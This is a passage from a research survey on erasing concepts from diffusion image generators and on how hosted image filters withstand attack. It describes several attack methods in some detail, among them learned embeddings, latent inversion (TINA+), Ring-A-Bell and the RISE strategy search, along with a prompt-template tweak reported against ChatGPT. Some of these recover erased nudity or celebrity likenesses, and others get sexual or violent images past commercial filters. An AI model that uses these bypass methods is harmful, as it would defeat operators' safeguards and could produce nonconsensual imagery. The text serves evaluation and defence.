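Blocking one learned embedding does not block the others. In the experiments for *SuMa*, embeddings still carried substantial information about every tested concept after several rounds of searching and blocking. But the embeddings overlapped, and later ones stopped working once the researchers removed the group of directions that the first three defined. There may therefore be only a few independent ways to reach a concept through the text.

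Other attacks search for a text prompt instead of an arbitrary vector. Prompting4Debugging (P4D) looks for text that makes the erased model's noise predictions match those of the original, so the attacker needs the weights of both. UnlearnDiffAtk needs only the erased model's weights and a picture of the target. *ReLAPSe* (2026) trains a language model to write the prompts, rewarding it when a prompt improves the erased model's noise predictions, and reports that the prompts also work on models that had concepts erased by other methods.

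Ring-A-Bell needs no access to the erased model's weights. It compares the text vectors of prompts with and without the concept, then searches for words whose vectors point in the direction of the difference. The attacker can do this with a separate text encoder and submit the result as an ordinary prompt, so the method can also be used against hosted models.

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, measured how much Ring-A-Bell helps to bring back erased concepts. They erased everyday categories such as airplanes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then used an object detector to check whether they still appeared in the images. With ordinary prompts, the erased concept appeared in 26.5 percent of ESD's images and 18.5 percent of UCE's. Ring-A-Bell raised these figures to 66.7 and 36.9 percent. The figure for Receler, an erasure method that trains against hostile prompts, was about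 15 percent with or without Ring-A-Bell.

Receler's result may mean that the concept is gone, or it may mean that Receler only blocked text prompts from producing it and the rest of the model can still generate it. Prompt attacks alone are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

### Avoidance and destruction

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, compared erased models in several ways. Their group is separate from the one that developed MACE and includes Minh Pham and Rohit Gandikota, the lead developer of ESD and UCE. They propose that erasure works by one of two mechanisms. In guidance-based avoidance, the model is steered away from the concept when prompted for it but could still generate it. In destruction-based removal, the prompt still guides the model toward the concept, but the model has become unlikely to generate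 it under any conditions and produces something similar instead.

The researchers erased 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ten were objects, including a church, a parachute and a garbage truck, and three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Four of the seven methods were UCE, STEREO and the two versions of ESD. The others were:

- RECE, which repeats a closed-form edit like UCE's against text vectors that revive the concept.
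- Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at denoising pictures of the concept.
- Task Vector, which fine-tunes a copy to draw the concept more readily and then changes the original's weights in the opposite direction.

The next table shows how often an image classifier recognized the erased object, first when the prompt simply named it and then under two attacks. The last column covers objects the model was supposed to keep.

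| Method | Name only | Learned embedding | UnlearnDiffAtk | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear successful when the prompt contains only the erased object's name, but their results differ sharply with learned embeddings. With these embeddings, the classifier recognized the erased object about as often as it recognized unrelated objects for UCE and ESD-x, which edit only cross-attention. ESD-u, which edits the other layers, was more resistant. The three most resistant methods also did the most damage to unrelated objects. A model that draws poorly in general will also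 draw the erased concept poorly, but this cannot explain the whole difference. The model edited with gradient ascent still drew about half of the unrelated objects recognizably and almost none of the erased ones.

Lu and colleagues then tried three probes that need no search for a special input. For inpainting, they hid the middle of a picture of the concept and had the erased model fill the gap. For partial completion, the original model carried out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model did the rest. For the noise probe, they used the ordinary prompt and added extra noise after each step, so that the denoising process could move further from its usual path.

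| Method | Inpainting, CLIP score inside the gap | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.5 | 78.0% | 78.0% | not reported |
| UCE | 26.9 | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% |
| ESD-x | 26.8 | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% |
| RECE | 26.3 | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% |
| ESD-u | 23.9 | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% |
| STEREO | 22.7 | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% |
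| Task Vector | 25.9 | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.8 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

Some methods that had resisted one attack failed these completion tests. RECE had limited UnlearnDiffAtk to a 7.2 percent success rate, but the classifier recognized the concept in 45.4 percent of pictures that the RECE model completed from the tenth step. For STEREO, the rate rose from 3.2 percent when the model started from the fifth step to 21.2 percent when it started from the tenth. Task Vector had resisted learned embeddings, but its model filled in recognizable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

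For inpainting, Lu and colleagues also report a classifier accuracy of 62 to 69 percent for every erased model, against 78 percent for the original. But the classifier saw the entire picture, and the gap covered only about a fifth of it, so the classifier could have recognized a church from the rest of the picture. The CLIP score in the table is more informative because it covers only the part that the erased model drew.

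The noise probe gives the cleanest evidence because it uses the original prompt and supplies no picture of the concept. It works partly by giving the model more chances, since the researchers made 24 pictures for each prompt and used CLIP to pick the one closest to the concept. These figures are therefore not comparable with those from a single attempt. Ordinary samplers that add moderate noise had already raised accuracy for ESD and UCE to between 13 and 21 percent, from near zero with a sampler that adds none. Choosing one picture out of 24 conveys less than five bits of information, far too little to describe a chainsaw or a French horn, so what the model drew must have come almost entirely from its own weights. This is strong evidence of avoidance for UCE and both versions of ESD, and Lu and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

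One proof sketch is meant to show that added noise can always bring back an erased concept with some probability. It adds little to the evidence because it assumes that the erased model has kept some information about the concept.

Another test supports the distinction between the two mechanisms. Lu and colleagues erased each concept with increasing strength and examined what appeared in its place. With Gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images moved steadily away from the concept and often settled on one consistent substitute. With ESD, the images changed abruptly and then varied widely, as if the model had received no prompt. They note, however, that avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes. They describe the two mechanisms as tendencies, and STEREO and Task Vector don't fit clearly into either.

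### Routes that use no text

A user can also bypass the prompt. Some samplers are deterministic, so the same starting noise always leads to the same picture. Latent inversion runs this calculation backward to estimate the starting noise that would produce an existing picture. An attacker can apply it to a picture of an erased concept and then generate from the resulting noise with an empty prompt. An edit tied to particular words has no effect in this case, because the prompt doesn't contain them.

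Weng and colleagues tested learned embeddings and inverted latents, each made with either the erased model's weights or those of a standard model with the same architecture. Ordinary prompts were the fifth scenario. When the attacker had the erased model's weights and used an empty prompt, the concept reappeared in more than 90 percent of pictures from models without adversarial training. An attacker who uses the standard model doesn't need the erased model's weights, but still has to submit an embedding or a latent. A hosted service that accepts only text and ordinary pictures doesn't directly allow this.

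Weng and colleagues also propose a defense, IRECE, which finds the region of the latent where the concept is forming and replaces that region with fresh noise. This reduced reappearances by up to 40 percent in the hardest test. IRECE uses the original, unerased model to find the region and runs during sampling, so it suits an operator better than a developer who is about to publish weights.

In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious claims for latent inversion. With an empty prompt, the small errors in ordinary inversion build up over many steps. TINA corrects them by adjusting the latent at each step until it is consistent with the erased model's predictions. It recovered nudity from every model they tested, including those that had resisted text-based attacks. The researchers called successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the knowledge remained. They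 later revised the method as TINA+.

The table compares five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after nudity erasure. Each figure is the share of attempts in which NudeNet detected nudity.

| Erasure method | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 50.5% | 69.0% | 76.1% | 74.7% | 86.4% |
| UCE | 29.5% | 76.1% | 78.9% | 49.3% | 97.5% |
| MACE | 6.3% | 75.4% | 81.7% | 50.0% | 93.2% |
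| AdvUnlearn | 2.1% | 18.3% | 23.2% | 76.8% | 92.4% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 15.5% | 13.4% | 2.8% | 73.7% |
| STEREO | 8.4% | 24.7% | 25.4% | 16.9% | 97.5% |

The ranking of the erasure methods clearly depends on the attack. MACE looks nearly perfect against Ring-A-Bell but weak against attackers who have the model's weights. AdvUnlearn withstands most optimized prompts but not learned embeddings. Small gaps mean little, though, because the test cases differ somewhat between attacks.

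Real people's likenesses show the same pattern. After STEREO erased three celebrities, five text-based attacks failed every time, but TINA+ produced pictures that a face-recognition program identified as Taylor Swift in 94 percent of cases, Adam Lambert in 64 percent and Elon Musk in 46 percent. TINA+ also works on PixArt, a generator with a newer architecture that uses a transformer in place of a U-Net. After ESD erased parachutes from PixArt, TINA+ recovered them in 42 of 50 attempts.

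*Revoking Amnesia* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes RevAm, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to change the path generation follows. The attacker must control the sampling code, which is possible with downloaded weights but not normally on a hosted service.

### When the attack supplies the concept

Attacks that use pictures supply the concept in their input, so bringing a concept back this way does not by itself show that the erased model kept it, though researchers often infer that it did. TINA+, for example, takes a picture of Taylor Swift and produces nearly the same picture. This is almost useless for obtaining forbidden images, because the attacker must already have one. The attack matters for what it might reveal about the model, which depends on whether the face came from the weights or from the input.

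Because erased concepts reappeared at high rates, Weng and colleagues conclude that erasure disrupts the link between text and picture without fully removing the concept. They may be right, but their test cannot establish this because, as they acknowledge, an inverted latent "inherently preserves concept-related information."

*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same team a few months later, exposed the problem by running the original TINA attack on a U-Net with random weights. That network had learned nothing about any artist or celebrity, so the attack should have failed. But the classifiers recognized Van Gogh's style in 60 percent of the results and Taylor Swift in 88 percent. Simple inversion, without TINA's corrections, scored 48 and 86 percent. Reconstructing a concept this way therefore does not prove that the model retains it.

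Suppose, as a simplified case, that a network always predicts that a latent contains no noise. Each backward step then only shrinks the latent, and each forward step enlarges it again. So the supposed starting noise is a faint copy of the picture, and the network returns the picture without having learned anything.

TINA+ looks for this kind of failure by measuring the latent's energy, the sum of its squared entries. If z₀ is the clean latent, D is the number of entries and ᾱₜ is the share of signal at step t, the expected energy after normal noising is

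E‖zₜ‖² = ᾱₜ · ‖z₀‖² + (1 − ᾱₜ) · D

A latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 entries for a standard picture. If the clean latent has an energy of 10,000 and ᾱₜ is 0.25, the expected energy is 0.25 × 10,000 + 0.75 × 16,384 = 14,788. In the simplified case where the latent only shrinks, the energy would be 2,500. Xiang and colleagues found a similar drop in energy in the random network. TINA+ penalizes paths whose energy falls far below the expected value. With this penalty and a better starting point, its success rate on the random network fell to zero for both Van Gogh and Taylor Swift.

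This was a real improvement, but a random network is easy to rule out because it can't draw anything. An erased model can still draw faces, bodies, buildings and brushstrokes. A competent generator that had never seen Taylor Swift might also reconstruct her from a well-chosen starting latent, much as a portrait painter can copy a photograph of a stranger. The energy penalty probably would not detect this. Xiang and colleagues report that the penalty stays inactive on ordinary Stable Diffusion because inversion there already follows a plausible path, and a generator trained without one celebrity should behave similarly.

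They also examined four models from which ESD had erased churches, parachutes, garbage trucks and fish, one concept per model. When they ran each concept's latents through the model with that concept erased, the internal activity formed four separate clusters. But each cluster came from a different network and from latents of a different kind of picture, so the separation may partly reflect those differences. The clusters therefore don't show that the models kept anything from before the erasure.

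Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues had encountered a version of this problem in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024). They cut a picture of a church into patches, shuffled them, inverted the shuffled picture through a model that had forgotten churches, and put the patches of the result back in order. A classifier no longer identified the picture as a church, but its CLIP similarity to the word fell by only 10 percent. The model probably had not learned what shuffled churches look like, so much of the content must have come through the input. The researchers reply that the shuffled picture needed a less likely starting noise and was reproduced less accurately. These measures are sensible because they test how natural the picture is for the model as well as whether the model can reproduce it. But a shuffled picture is strange in many ways besides being unfamiliar, so it is a poor substitute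 for an ordinary picture of something the model never learned.

Other probes have the same weakness to different degrees. In partial completion, the half-finished picture comes from the unerased original and may already contain the outline of a church. But every erased model receives the same kind of picture, so the input alone cannot explain why the classifier recognized the object in 62.1 percent of UCE's completions and only 3.2 percent of those from gradient ascent. In the final version of their paper, Lu and colleagues add a probe in which a small classifier pushes the latent toward the concept at each step. This probe found traces of the concept in models that had resisted other probes, but the guiding classifier had learned to recognize the concept and could have supplied part of it.

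A learned embedding can hold much less information about a picture than a latent can. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an embedding has 768 numbers and a latent has 16,384, and the same embedding has to work from many different starting points. But even a prompt can supply a concept indirectly. A model that had never seen a zebra might draw something close to one when asked for a horse with black and white stripes.

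### The control that would separate the explanations

A fair test would compare an erased model with one that never learned the concept. Researchers would train two generators with the same architecture on the same data, except that one dataset would contain no pictures of the concept. They would then erase the concept from the generator that had learned it and attack both with the same inputs. If an attack succeeded 60 percent of the time on the erased model and 55 percent on the other, most of its success would come from the input or from the model's general ability to generate images. If it succeeded only 5 percent of the time on the model that never learned the concept, the erased model would have kept some of what it had learned about it.

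Pham and colleagues ran part of this test by training two small diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and leaving one digit out of the second model's data. Textual inversion worked significantly worse for the missing digit. They saw the same tendency in Stable Diffusion 1.4 when they compared well-represented concepts with ones that were probably absent from its training data. These results support using learned embeddings as evidence that UCE and ESD-x leave a concept in place. But digits are far simpler than photographs, and worse performance is not the same as failure, so a low success rate could still come from the embedding itself.

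None of the studies of latent inversion described above reports such a comparison on a full-size generator. Cost is one reason. *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024) states that images from a retrained model should be the ground truth for erasure, but that retraining was too expensive for its researchers. The concept's boundaries are also hard to define, as they are when filtering training data.

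The erasure method in *VISUALERASE* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It trains a model on pairs of pictures, one showing the concept and the other edited to remove it. Given a noisy version of the original, the model learns to produce the edited one, both with the usual prompt and with an empty prompt. The table shows how often attacks recovered Van Gogh's style.

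| Model | UnlearnDiffAtk | Learned embedding | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 96% | 60% | 76% |
| ESD | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| MACE | 56% | 26% | 72% |
| STEREO | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% |

VisualErase still produces ordinary pictures of nearly the original quality, so TINA+ does not automatically succeed against every competent generator. This makes it more plausible that the higher scores for ESD and MACE reflect something those models kept. But VisualErase does not show what happens when a model has never learned the concept, because its training directly targets the route that TINA+ uses. To turn a noisy Van Gogh into a realistic landscape, the model may need to recognize it as a Van Gogh. An attack can therefore fail even if the model still holds information about the concept, and it can also succeed if the model holds none.

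The VisualErase researchers also found that NudeNet often reports nudity in censored or non-explicit pictures, and used a vision-language model instead. The nudity figures for earlier attacks, which relied on NudeNet, may therefore be too high.

The evidence that erased concepts remain in the model is strongest for UCE and ESD. Adding noise brought erased objects back with only the original prompt. Learned embeddings recovered them far more often than noise did for UCE and ESD-x, but only slightly more often for ESD-u. For methods such as STEREO and SalUn, the highest recovery rates come from latent inversion, and its input could account for much of the result. Some of the models needed for a better test already exist, including Creţu and colleagues' generators trained with and without most pictures of children. Running TINA+ on pictures of their cartoon character, which was not in Stable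 Diffusion 1.4's training data, would show how often it appears to recover something the model never learned.

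## How filters hold up against users who try to get past them

Most of the attacks on erased models in the previous section required the model's weights. Users of a hosted service can only submit a prompt, perhaps with a picture, and get back an image or a refusal. But they can do this many times, and they learn something about what the filters block from each result. The main doubt about filtering on hosted services is whether a classifier can withstand this repeated testing.

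### Early attacks

In 2022, Rando and colleagues found it easy to generate disturbing pictures that the Stable Diffusion safety checker let through. CompVis had kept the list of forbidden concepts secret, so developers who used the model could easily overlook that the list left out violence and gore. Rando and colleagues argued that developers should document their safety measures fully so that outsiders can help improve them. Secrecy has not protected hosted services either. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper reverse-engineered the filters around OpenAI's DALL·E in *Exposing the Guardrails*.

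*SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first automated attack on such filters. With only black-box access, a program replaces the words that trigger a filter with others that still produce a similar picture, and it learns from the service's responses which replacements work. The researchers treated the number of queries as a cost because services often charge for each one.

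Three years later, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in *RISE*. It worked about as well on the original test models as its developers had reported. But on DALL·E 3, a hosted OpenAI model from 2023, it produced no pictures that human reviewers accepted as violations. Commercial services now combine prompt checks, image checks and generators trained to avoid forbidden content, and operators often block attacks after researchers publish them.

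### Predicting a picture and judging one

A prompt filter has to predict the picture from the prompt alone, but the generator adds details the prompt doesn't mention and draws a different picture from each starting noise. Suppose a prompt leads to a forbidden picture 2 percent of the time. Blocking it stops about 49 harmless pictures for every forbidden one, while allowing it lets the forbidden one through. Even hostile prompts often produce harmless pictures, as most of the violence prompts did in OpenAI's test of Images 2.5.

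Attacks written in ordinary words are harder to filter than attacks that inject meaningless symbols. Qi and colleagues tested their prompt filter, SafeGuider, against published attacks on Stable Diffusion. Attacks using meaningless symbols succeeded at most 1.12 percent of the time, while those using euphemisms and other ordinary words succeeded 1.34 to 5.48 percent of the time. Odd symbols are a warning sign, but words that can serve as euphemisms also appear in innocent prompts. Commercial moderation services let through between 2.06 and 99.16 percent of attacks, so an operator can't assume that a filter from a well-known company will work.

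Sometimes each part of a prompt is acceptable but the relationship between them is not. Choi and Seo (2026) wrote 240 prompts for politically sensitive pictures of 36 public figures, and OpenAI's GPT image services blocked all of them. When the researchers obscured how the people in each prompt were connected, up to 86 percent of attempts succeeded.

An output filter avoids these problems because it examines the finished picture, but it can still miss forbidden content in an unfamiliar setting. For *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards*, researchers generated 36,000 pictures that placed such content in varied contexts. Classifiers, including GPT-4o and Gemini, misjudged between 4.1 and 36 percent of the nude and sexual ones. The researchers then trained a language model on these failures to rewrite prompts, which made the resulting pictures up to six times as likely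 to evade detection. Hosted services, including DALL·E 3 and Google's Nano Banana, showed the same weaknesses.

Other failures come from the policy that the filter enforces. *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (Tech Times UK, October 2026) described a test by *The Guardian* of chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Several removed hijabs from simulated portraits but refused some requests to remove dresses. A picture of a woman with uncovered hair would pass any ordinary nudity classifier. The harm is exposing someone who chose to be covered, so a filter can recognize it only if it compares the original picture with the edited one and the operator's policy treats the change as a violation.

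### RISE: a search against current commercial systems

The most detailed recent test of hosted filters is RISE, which Kharlapenko and colleagues published in September 2026. They work for White Circle, an AI security company with a commercial interest in showing that existing filters can fail.

Earlier automated attacks mostly reworded one prompt at a time. This works poorly when a service blocks almost everything, because the attacking program rarely has a success to learn from. RISE instead searches for general strategies. A language model uses each strategy to write many prompts, and a second model scores the resulting pictures. RISE keeps and alters the strategies that score best. After about 2,500 requests to a service, it stops searching and uses another 1,500 on the five best strategies. It needs no access to the image generator's weights and no prompts already known to work.

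Kharlapenko and colleagues first examined how earlier studies had measured success. They labeled about 1,300 pictures by hand as explicit violations, borderline cases, or weak or no violations, and counted only the explicit ones. Across four commercial models, NudeNet found 5 to 24 percent of the explicit violations. InternVL2, a vision-language model, found 79 to 95 percent, but at most 35 percent of the pictures it flagged were actual violations.

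These errors had a large effect on published results. One earlier attack, RPG-RT, had a reported success rate of 31 percent on DALL·E 3. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran it, NudeNet counted a success for 17 of 33 prompts. A stricter judge counted only 3 of the 990 pictures as successes, so at most 3 prompts succeeded. They caution that their versions of earlier attacks may perform worse than the originals, some of which depended on private data. NudeNet's low detection rates were also measured on heavily filtered services, where the pictures that get through tend to be subtle, so the rates may not apply to its counts for erased versions of Stable Diffusion.

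RISE uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as its own judge, with written criteria for each category. The researchers revised these criteria after inspecting false alarms in trial runs, then froze them before the main tests. For nudity, Gemini found 70 to 91 percent of the explicit violations, and 51 to 68 percent of its flags were correct. This accuracy is good enough to guide a search but not to support a final claim, so people checked the nudity results by hand.

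RISE makes three pictures from each prompt and counts the prompt as successful if at least one is a violation. The next table gives the share of successful prompts. The nudity figures count only violations that people confirmed. Most of the other figures are estimates, calculated by multiplying the share of prompts Gemini flagged by the share of its flags that people confirmed in a sample. For example, Gemini flagged 54.9 percent of the violence prompts on Nano Banana 2, but people agreed with only about 38 percent of the flags they checked, so the estimate is 20.9 percent.

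| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

Newer systems were not consistently easier or harder to get past. GPT-Image-2, which OpenAI released in 2026, let through a quarter as much nudity as DALL·E 3. Both 2026 models did much worse than DALL·E 3 on violence and self-injury, although the researchers had given RISE a different prompt-writing model for those categories because the usual one found too few violations. Leng and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* that better understanding of prompts can make a generator less safe. A model that understands an indirect description can draw what an older one would have missed. The companies may also have set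 looser rules for blood and injury than for nudity.

The results for these other categories are less certain because human raters agreed less about them. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among raters on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity but only 0.24 to 0.38 for the other categories on DALL·E 3. Raters might disagree, for example, about whether a red liquid looks like blood. An output filter has to make the same judgments, and training can't give it a clear boundary where people don't have one.

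At the measured rate for nudity, someone who already had RISE's best strategies would need 91 prompts, or 273 pictures, for a 95 percent chance of success on GPT-Image-2, and 21 prompts, or 63 pictures, on DALL·E 3. Leonardo.ai, another commercial service, was far weaker. People confirmed violations for 40.1 percent of prompts there while RISE was still searching, so about six prompts would give the same chance. Whether filters hold therefore depends a good deal on who runs them. It can also depend on the customer, since OpenAI offers a more permissive moderation setting for its GPT-Image models. The GPT-Image-2 results are for the stricter default.

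OpenAI's own tests of Images 2.0 found a similar rate, with 2.07 percent of hostile sexual prompts ending in an unsafe picture. RISE's 3.3 percent covers three pictures per prompt, which would be about 1.1 percent per picture if the three were independent. The tests used different prompts and different judges, so the results may be close partly by chance. But two organizations with opposite interests both found that hostile requests for sexual content succeed at a low rate, but clearly above zero. Kharlapenko and colleagues did not test the later Images 2.5.

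### What happened when researchers reported a weakness

RISE was a large automated search, but the British security company Mindgard found a problem in ChatGPT with much less effort. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), Mindgard made small changes to a widely known prompt template, and ChatGPT produced sexualized and violent pictures that the prompt had not explicitly requested. A prompt filter has little to detect here, so blocking such pictures depends mostly on the output filter.

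The researchers alerted OpenAI in May 2026 and received only an automated reply, bdnews24 (2026) reported. They believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they got around the block easily. After the BBC contacted it, OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of request and that it combines automated moderation with human review. Mindgard then found ways around the new safeguards.

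Mindgard had earlier shown that ChatGPT could be made to produce nude deepfakes of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed this, but the researchers showed the BBC a new picture made with a different approach, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the prompt behind the ChatGPT findings also worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot.

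Mindgard sells this kind of testing, and the news reports give no success rates, so we can't compare its findings with RISE's. The findings do show that blocking one version of an attack may leave similar versions working, and that the same weakness can affect companies with separate safeguards.

### Whether any filter could be complete

Critics of filtering sometimes argue that no filter can catch everything, even in principle. For prompt filters, the argument depends on the filter using less computing power than the generator, because operators want it to run much faster. A user could then write a request as a puzzle that the generator can solve but the filter can't solve in the time it has. The filter can't distinguish puzzles with harmless answers from those with forbidden ones, so it has to block them all or let them all through. This attack was far-fetched for Stable Diffusion 1.4,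 which could not solve puzzles, but it is less so for Images 2.0, which has a thinking mode that OpenAI describes as adding reasoning and tool use to image generation.

An output filter avoids this difficulty because the generator finishes after a fixed amount of work, and the filter can then examine the result instead of predicting it. However, the filter can't determine facts that aren't in the picture, such as whether a nude picture shows a real person who never consented. A user can also request two acceptable pictures and combine them into a forbidden one on their own computer, where the operator's filter can't check it.

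These arguments are sound, but they rule out only a filter that catches all harmful images while allowing every harmless request. A filter that blocks every request would catch them all. Erasure involves a similar tradeoff. A model that cannot draw nudity avoids the problem of consent only because it also cannot produce medical illustrations and life drawings that include nudity, and an operator could achieve the same result by filtering out all nudity.

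The arguments also don't establish how hard a gap is to find, only that one exists. A user might need 60 attempts or 60 million. If one attempt in a million succeeds, a user needs about 3 million attempts for a 95 percent chance of success, so few people would ever get past such a filter even though it is incomplete.

### Making repeated attempts expensive

Defenders of filtering argue that testing with a fixed set of prompts misses much of what protects a hosted service. The operator can limit how many images each account makes, close accounts that trigger too many blocks, and retrain its classifiers on the attacks it discovers.

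We can calculate the effect of closing accounts. Suppose each request produces a forbidden picture with probability r, triggers a block with probability b, and otherwise produces a harmless picture. The operator closes the account after k blocks. Harmless pictures change nothing, so consider only the requests that end in a forbidden picture or a block. Each of these is a block with probability b / (r + b), and the user fails if the first k are all blocks. The chance of getting at least one forbidden picture before the account closes is therefore

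1 − (b / (r + b))ᵏ

For sexual content, OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5 give r = 0.52 percent and b = 89.1 percent. If the operator allowed three blocks, the chance of success would be about 1.7 percent per account, and a user would need 172 accounts for a 95 percent chance. For violence and gore, r is nearly the same at 0.64 percent, but b is only 16.3 percent. The chance of success rises to about 11 percent per account, and 26 accounts would be enough. Closing accounts works best when the filter blocks most failed attempts, because a user whose failed attempts mostly produce harmless pictures can keep trying for longer.

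The three-block rule is only an illustration, since OpenAI has not published one for images. A real operator would also have to consider innocent users. If a filter wrongly blocked 1 percent of harmless requests, someone who made 300 such requests would be blocked three times on average.

Request limits mainly slow the search for a new attack. At 50 pictures a day, RISE's 4,000 requests would take 80 days on one account. But business customers need higher limits, and Kharlapenko and colleagues completed thousands of requests to commercial services. Limits and bans are also less effective once an attack is public. Strategies that RISE discovered often worked for scenarios beyond the original search, and Mindgard started from an already well-known template. One person can search for an attack using accounts they don't mind losing, and others can then succeed within a few attempts.

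Retraining is the defense against shared attacks, and there is good evidence that attacks lose their effect over time. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 2,048 prompts released in 2025 by the developers of an attack called DREAM. About 0.8 percent got through on DALL·E 3, as judged by Gemini, and none did on GPT-Image-2. Choi and Seo's multi-layer defense against their own attack lowered its success rate from as much as 86 percent to 11 percent. OpenAI says it trains its safety reasoning model on feedback it has collected and has expanded the monitoring it does after pictures reach users.

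An operator can also make a filter stricter. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this locally by placing OpenAI's moderation classifier around FLUX.2 klein, an open-weight generator. They trained an earlier type of attack against a permissive threshold until 13 percent of its pictures were violations. When they lowered the classifier's blocking threshold, the attack's success rate fell to zero, and training it against the stricter filter didn't work because it almost never succeeded. In smaller runs, RISE still reached a 2.9 percent success rate against the strict filter, as measured with Gemini.

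A fixed test can therefore make a service look worse than it is, because it leaves out the accounts an attacker would lose, or better than it is, because it leaves out what the attacker would learn from each refusal. A more useful test would run against the live service, with its normal limits and bans, and report how many accounts the attacker lost and how much time and money they spent for each forbidden picture. It would also need to measure how quickly the operator responds, because an attack keeps working until someone notices it. In Mindgard's case, OpenAI received the first report in May and was still adding safeguards in June.

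## What each approach costs in image quality and wrongful blocking

A stricter filter completely stopped one of the attacks on FLUX.2 klein, but stricter filters also block more harmless pictures. Similarly, stronger erasure tends to spoil pictures that have little to do with the erased concept. A developer choosing between them would want to know which does less harm to ordinary users for the same amount of protection, but the evidence comes from separate tests. Academic benchmarks compare erasure with inference-time steering, while the best figures on wrongful blocking come from OpenAI's tests of its own filters.

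### Thirteen methods on the same prompts

The broadest comparison comes from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, who applied 13 methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Four of them steer the picture during sampling: the negative prompt and three strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). The other nine change the weights. They include ESD, UCE, MACE, SalUn and AdvUnlearn, along with three methods that need a brief introduction:

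- SPM trains a small add-on and weakens its effect when a prompt is far in meaning from the erased concept.
- AC uses harmless pictures to teach the model a replacement for the concept.
- SelfD uses harmless pictures to learn a direction that leads away from it.

The researchers collected 5,637 prompts from four sources. Most came from I2P, and the rest came from Lexica (a website of AI-generated pictures), sentences on the message board 4chan, and a template filled in with offensive phrases. The unedited model made 8,015 pictures from these prompts. Three experts labeled each picture for nudity, violence and horror, and a majority vote settled disagreements. By this standard, 42.3 percent of the pictures were unsafe.

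Chen and colleagues then looked for a classifier whose labels matched the experts' and chose VQA, a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a picture. It found 95 percent of the pictures that people had labeled as horror, while another safety classifier, MHSC, found 16 percent. They used VQA to classify all the pictures from the edited models, so the human labels support the final results only indirectly.

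The main measure is the erasure proportion:

EP = (N_original − N) / N_original

EP is the percentage by which a safeguard reduces the number of unsafe pictures, from N_original with the unedited model to N with the safeguard in place. If the count falls from 1,000 to 300, EP is 70 percent. A negative EP means the safeguard increased the count.

In the main test, the researchers tried to remove all three themes at once, using 14 keywords that ranged from "nudity" to "exposed bone". Methods that learn from pictures received 600 of them. A second test used 501 adversarial prompts from Ring-A-Bell. To measure side effects, the researchers generated pictures from 10,000 COCO captions and calculated FID, for which lower is better, and the CLIP score and ImageReward, for which higher is better. ImageReward predicts how well people would think a picture fits its prompt.

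| Method | EP, ordinary prompts | EP, adversarial prompts | FID | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD, maximum | 91.8% | 96.1% | 33.43 | 23.75 | −0.31 |
| SLD, strong | 80.2% | 73.6% | 27.72 | 24.66 | −0.11 |
| Negative prompt | 71.7% | 34.3% | 26.32 | 25.05 | −0.06 |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.6% | 94.0% | 22.24 | 23.20 | −0.65 |
| SalUn | 64.0% | 55.9% | 24.70 | 24.64 | −0.19 |
| SLD, medium | 58.4% | 32.0% | 24.02 | 25.47 | 0.02 |
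| SelfD | 55.5% | 10.8% | 30.01 | 24.59 | −0.58 |
| MACE | 33.5% | 85.0% | 51.24 | 16.39 | −1.88 |
| AC | 29.0% | 22.2% | 19.26 | 26.02 | 0.03 |
| UCE | 26.1% | 45.6% | 33.67 | 23.58 | −0.76 |
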